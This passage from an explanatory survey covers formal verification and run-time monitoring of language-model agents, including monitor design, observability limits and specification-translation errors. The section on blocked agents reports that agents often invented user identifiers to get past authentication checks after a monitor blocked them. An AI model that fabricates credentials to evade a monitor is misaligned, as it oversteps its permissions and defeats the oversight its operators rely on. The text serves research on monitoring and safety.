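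Multiplying probabilities can be equally misleading. Suppose that Ana's address leaks only if two filters both miss it, and each filter misses 5 per cent of addresses. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.25 per cent. If they fail on the same unusual addresses, both may miss 5 per cent, twenty times as many. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the probability of a policy violation that hold however the errors are correlated. In this example the bound would be 5 per cent. The bound is still reliable only if the error rate used for each filter is right.

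### Checking the run as it happens

Run-time verification does not require a model of the agent's choices. A monitor reads the events of the actual run and updates its verdict after each one. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) turns requirements for language-model agents into finite automata that read the agent's tool calls. The automata's verdicts distinguish a requirement that has not yet been met from one that can no longer be met.

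The table applies these verdicts to two requirements for Ben, a safety property and the response property.

| Event | Ben never refuses twice in a row | Every request is eventually followed by help |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks | met so far | unmet so far |
| Ben refuses | met so far | unmet so far |
| Ana asks | met so far | unmet so far |
| Ben refuses | violated for good | unmet so far |
| The session ends | violated | violated |

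An unfinished run can show that Ben has violated the first requirement, a safety property, because nothing he does later can undo two refusals in a row. It cannot show that he has violated the second, a liveness property, because he may still help next time, however often he has refused.

The last row is consistent with this because ending the session changes the property. In a session that ends, "eventually" means "before the end", so a request still without help at that point has failed. Xiao and colleagues use this finite meaning for agents because agents' sessions end. If the app closes all requests on the day of the party, Ana can find out that evening whether Ben has met the requirement.

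Xiao and colleagues' monitors also block actions, but only those that would make a violation permanent. A monitor can therefore withhold a refund that lacks approval, but it can't prevent a failure to help, because there is no action to block.

Their requirements can include assumptions about the environment, for example that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. The monitor then reports a failed assumption separately from a failure by the agent. The same idea could help when a model is inadequate. If a proof about Ana and Ben assumes that nobody helps unasked, a monitor can detect an unrequested favour and warn them that the proof no longer applies.

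#### What the monitor can see

A monitor still depends on assumptions about what it can observe of the run. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) states the basic condition that two histories the monitor cannot tell apart must have the same correct verdict. Suppose a monitor for the balance property counts favours but doesn't record who did them. Two favours from Ben take d to 2, while one from each neighbour leaves it at 0. The monitor counts two favours in both cases, so no program could make it reliable.

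Leaving out events that seem irrelevant can also change the verdict. Suppose an agent needs an approval that is no more than six events old. If the monitor leaves out routine diagnostic messages, it counts fewer events since the approval, so an expired approval may appear valid.

Ferrando proves that a monitor can keep every completed action within a safety policy under four conditions:

- Every action passes through a point where the monitor can hold it back.
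- The system handles checks and actions one at a time, so nothing changes between an action's check and its execution.
- The monitor rejects every action that would violate the policy.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really stops the action.

A single tool call that bypasses the monitor violates the first condition, much as a transition missing from a model invalidates a proof about it. The modeller now has to list the ways an agent can affect the world, which is usually easier than listing everything it might decide to do.

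Suppose a policy forbids unapproved requests, and the monitor blocks one that the agent makes. If the monitor treats the blocked attempt as a permanent violation, it will reject every later request, including approved ones. Ferrando therefore separates attempts, which should be recorded, from completed actions, which determine whether the next request is safe.

#### What agents do when a monitor blocks them

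Deleting a forbidden step from a transition system leaves the other steps unchanged, but a real agent may respond to a blocked action by trying something it would not otherwise have done. Dantas and colleagues studied agents on simulated customer-service tasks, in which a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents often invented user identifiers to get past the authentication checks.

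The study covered two language models, and nobody has independently replicated its figures. Agent-C, another system in the survey, did better by steering the language model towards a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and measured task performance rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. Predicting whether an agent will finish its task under a monitor therefore requires knowing how the agent reacts to being blocked, as well as which actions are forbidden.

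### Errors in the translation

Before any of these checks, someone has to translate what people want into a formal language, and a language model can do this quickly but sometimes incorrectly. For example, "whenever Ana asks, Ben eventually helps" is G(ask → F help) in temporal logic. With one bracket in the wrong place, it becomes (G ask) → F help, which means "if Ana asks at every moment, Ben eventually helps". Ana can't ask at every moment because she has to wait for replies, so the formula is true on every path, including the one where Ben always refuses, and a model checker would accept it.

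Dantas and colleagues consider this kind of error the main bottleneck in verifying language-model agents. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which language models translate descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. GPT-4o, without examples, wrote valid PDDL in 96.1 per cent of cases, but only 24.8 per cent of its translations had the right meaning. The best model trained further for the task reached 34.2 per cent. A PDDL problem specifies the starting state and the goal, so a mistranslation can give the planner the wrong starting state or the wrong goal.

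GPT-4o came out in 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do, but they show that valid syntax is weak evidence of correct meaning. One safeguard is to test a translated formula on a few short histories where everybody agrees whether it should hold. A history in which Ben refuses until the end of the session would expose the misplaced bracket.

The evidence for many other results in this field is also weak. Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims with an adapted version of GRADE, a rating system from medicine. Seven received the lowest grade, Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They include the translation figures, ProbGuard's early warnings and the result about blocked agents. The other two received Moderate.

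One person did the original screening for the survey. When three of the survey's authors repeated the search in September 2026, they found ten earlier papers that qualified but were missing, including the one on AgentGuard. The survey discusses AgentGuard but does not count it among the 38 studies.

### Testing predictions before the run

It takes an experiment to find out whether a formal model predicts how a language-model agent will behave. Researchers have to write down the model and derive predictions from it before they run the agents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did this with a model of coordination, which specifies who communicates with whom, who decides, and how the group combines its answers.

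One study compared five arrangements of agents that forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions. All five used the same language model, tools and prompt template, so that a difference in results would not simply reflect better information. For each arrangement, the study predicted how well calibrated the forecasts would be (whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time) and how well they would separate events that happen from events that don't. It then tested the arrangements on 100 questions from a prediction market, all settled after the language model's training data ended.

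Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that three of the five predictions came true. This is weak support, because if each prediction had an even chance of success, at least three would succeed half the time. They also found no statistically significant difference between any two arrangements after correcting for the number of comparisons.

This experiment didn't test a BDI model or a normative one. Dantas and colleagues sort the methods in their survey into six groups, including temporal logic, theorem proving and probabilistic methods, but none for BDI models or normative systems. However, their survey was about ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour, so it doesn't show whether anyone has tested such models as predictors.

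A researcher could test a normative model by giving two language-model agents the asking norm, predicting which requests they will make if they comply, and counting the departures. A BDI model would be harder to test because the researcher has to infer the agent's beliefs and plans from outside. A model with enough plans can explain almost any past run, so the researcher should fix the plans first and judge them only on new runs. The model should also predict better than a simple baseline, such as assuming that the agent will do what it has most often done in the same state.
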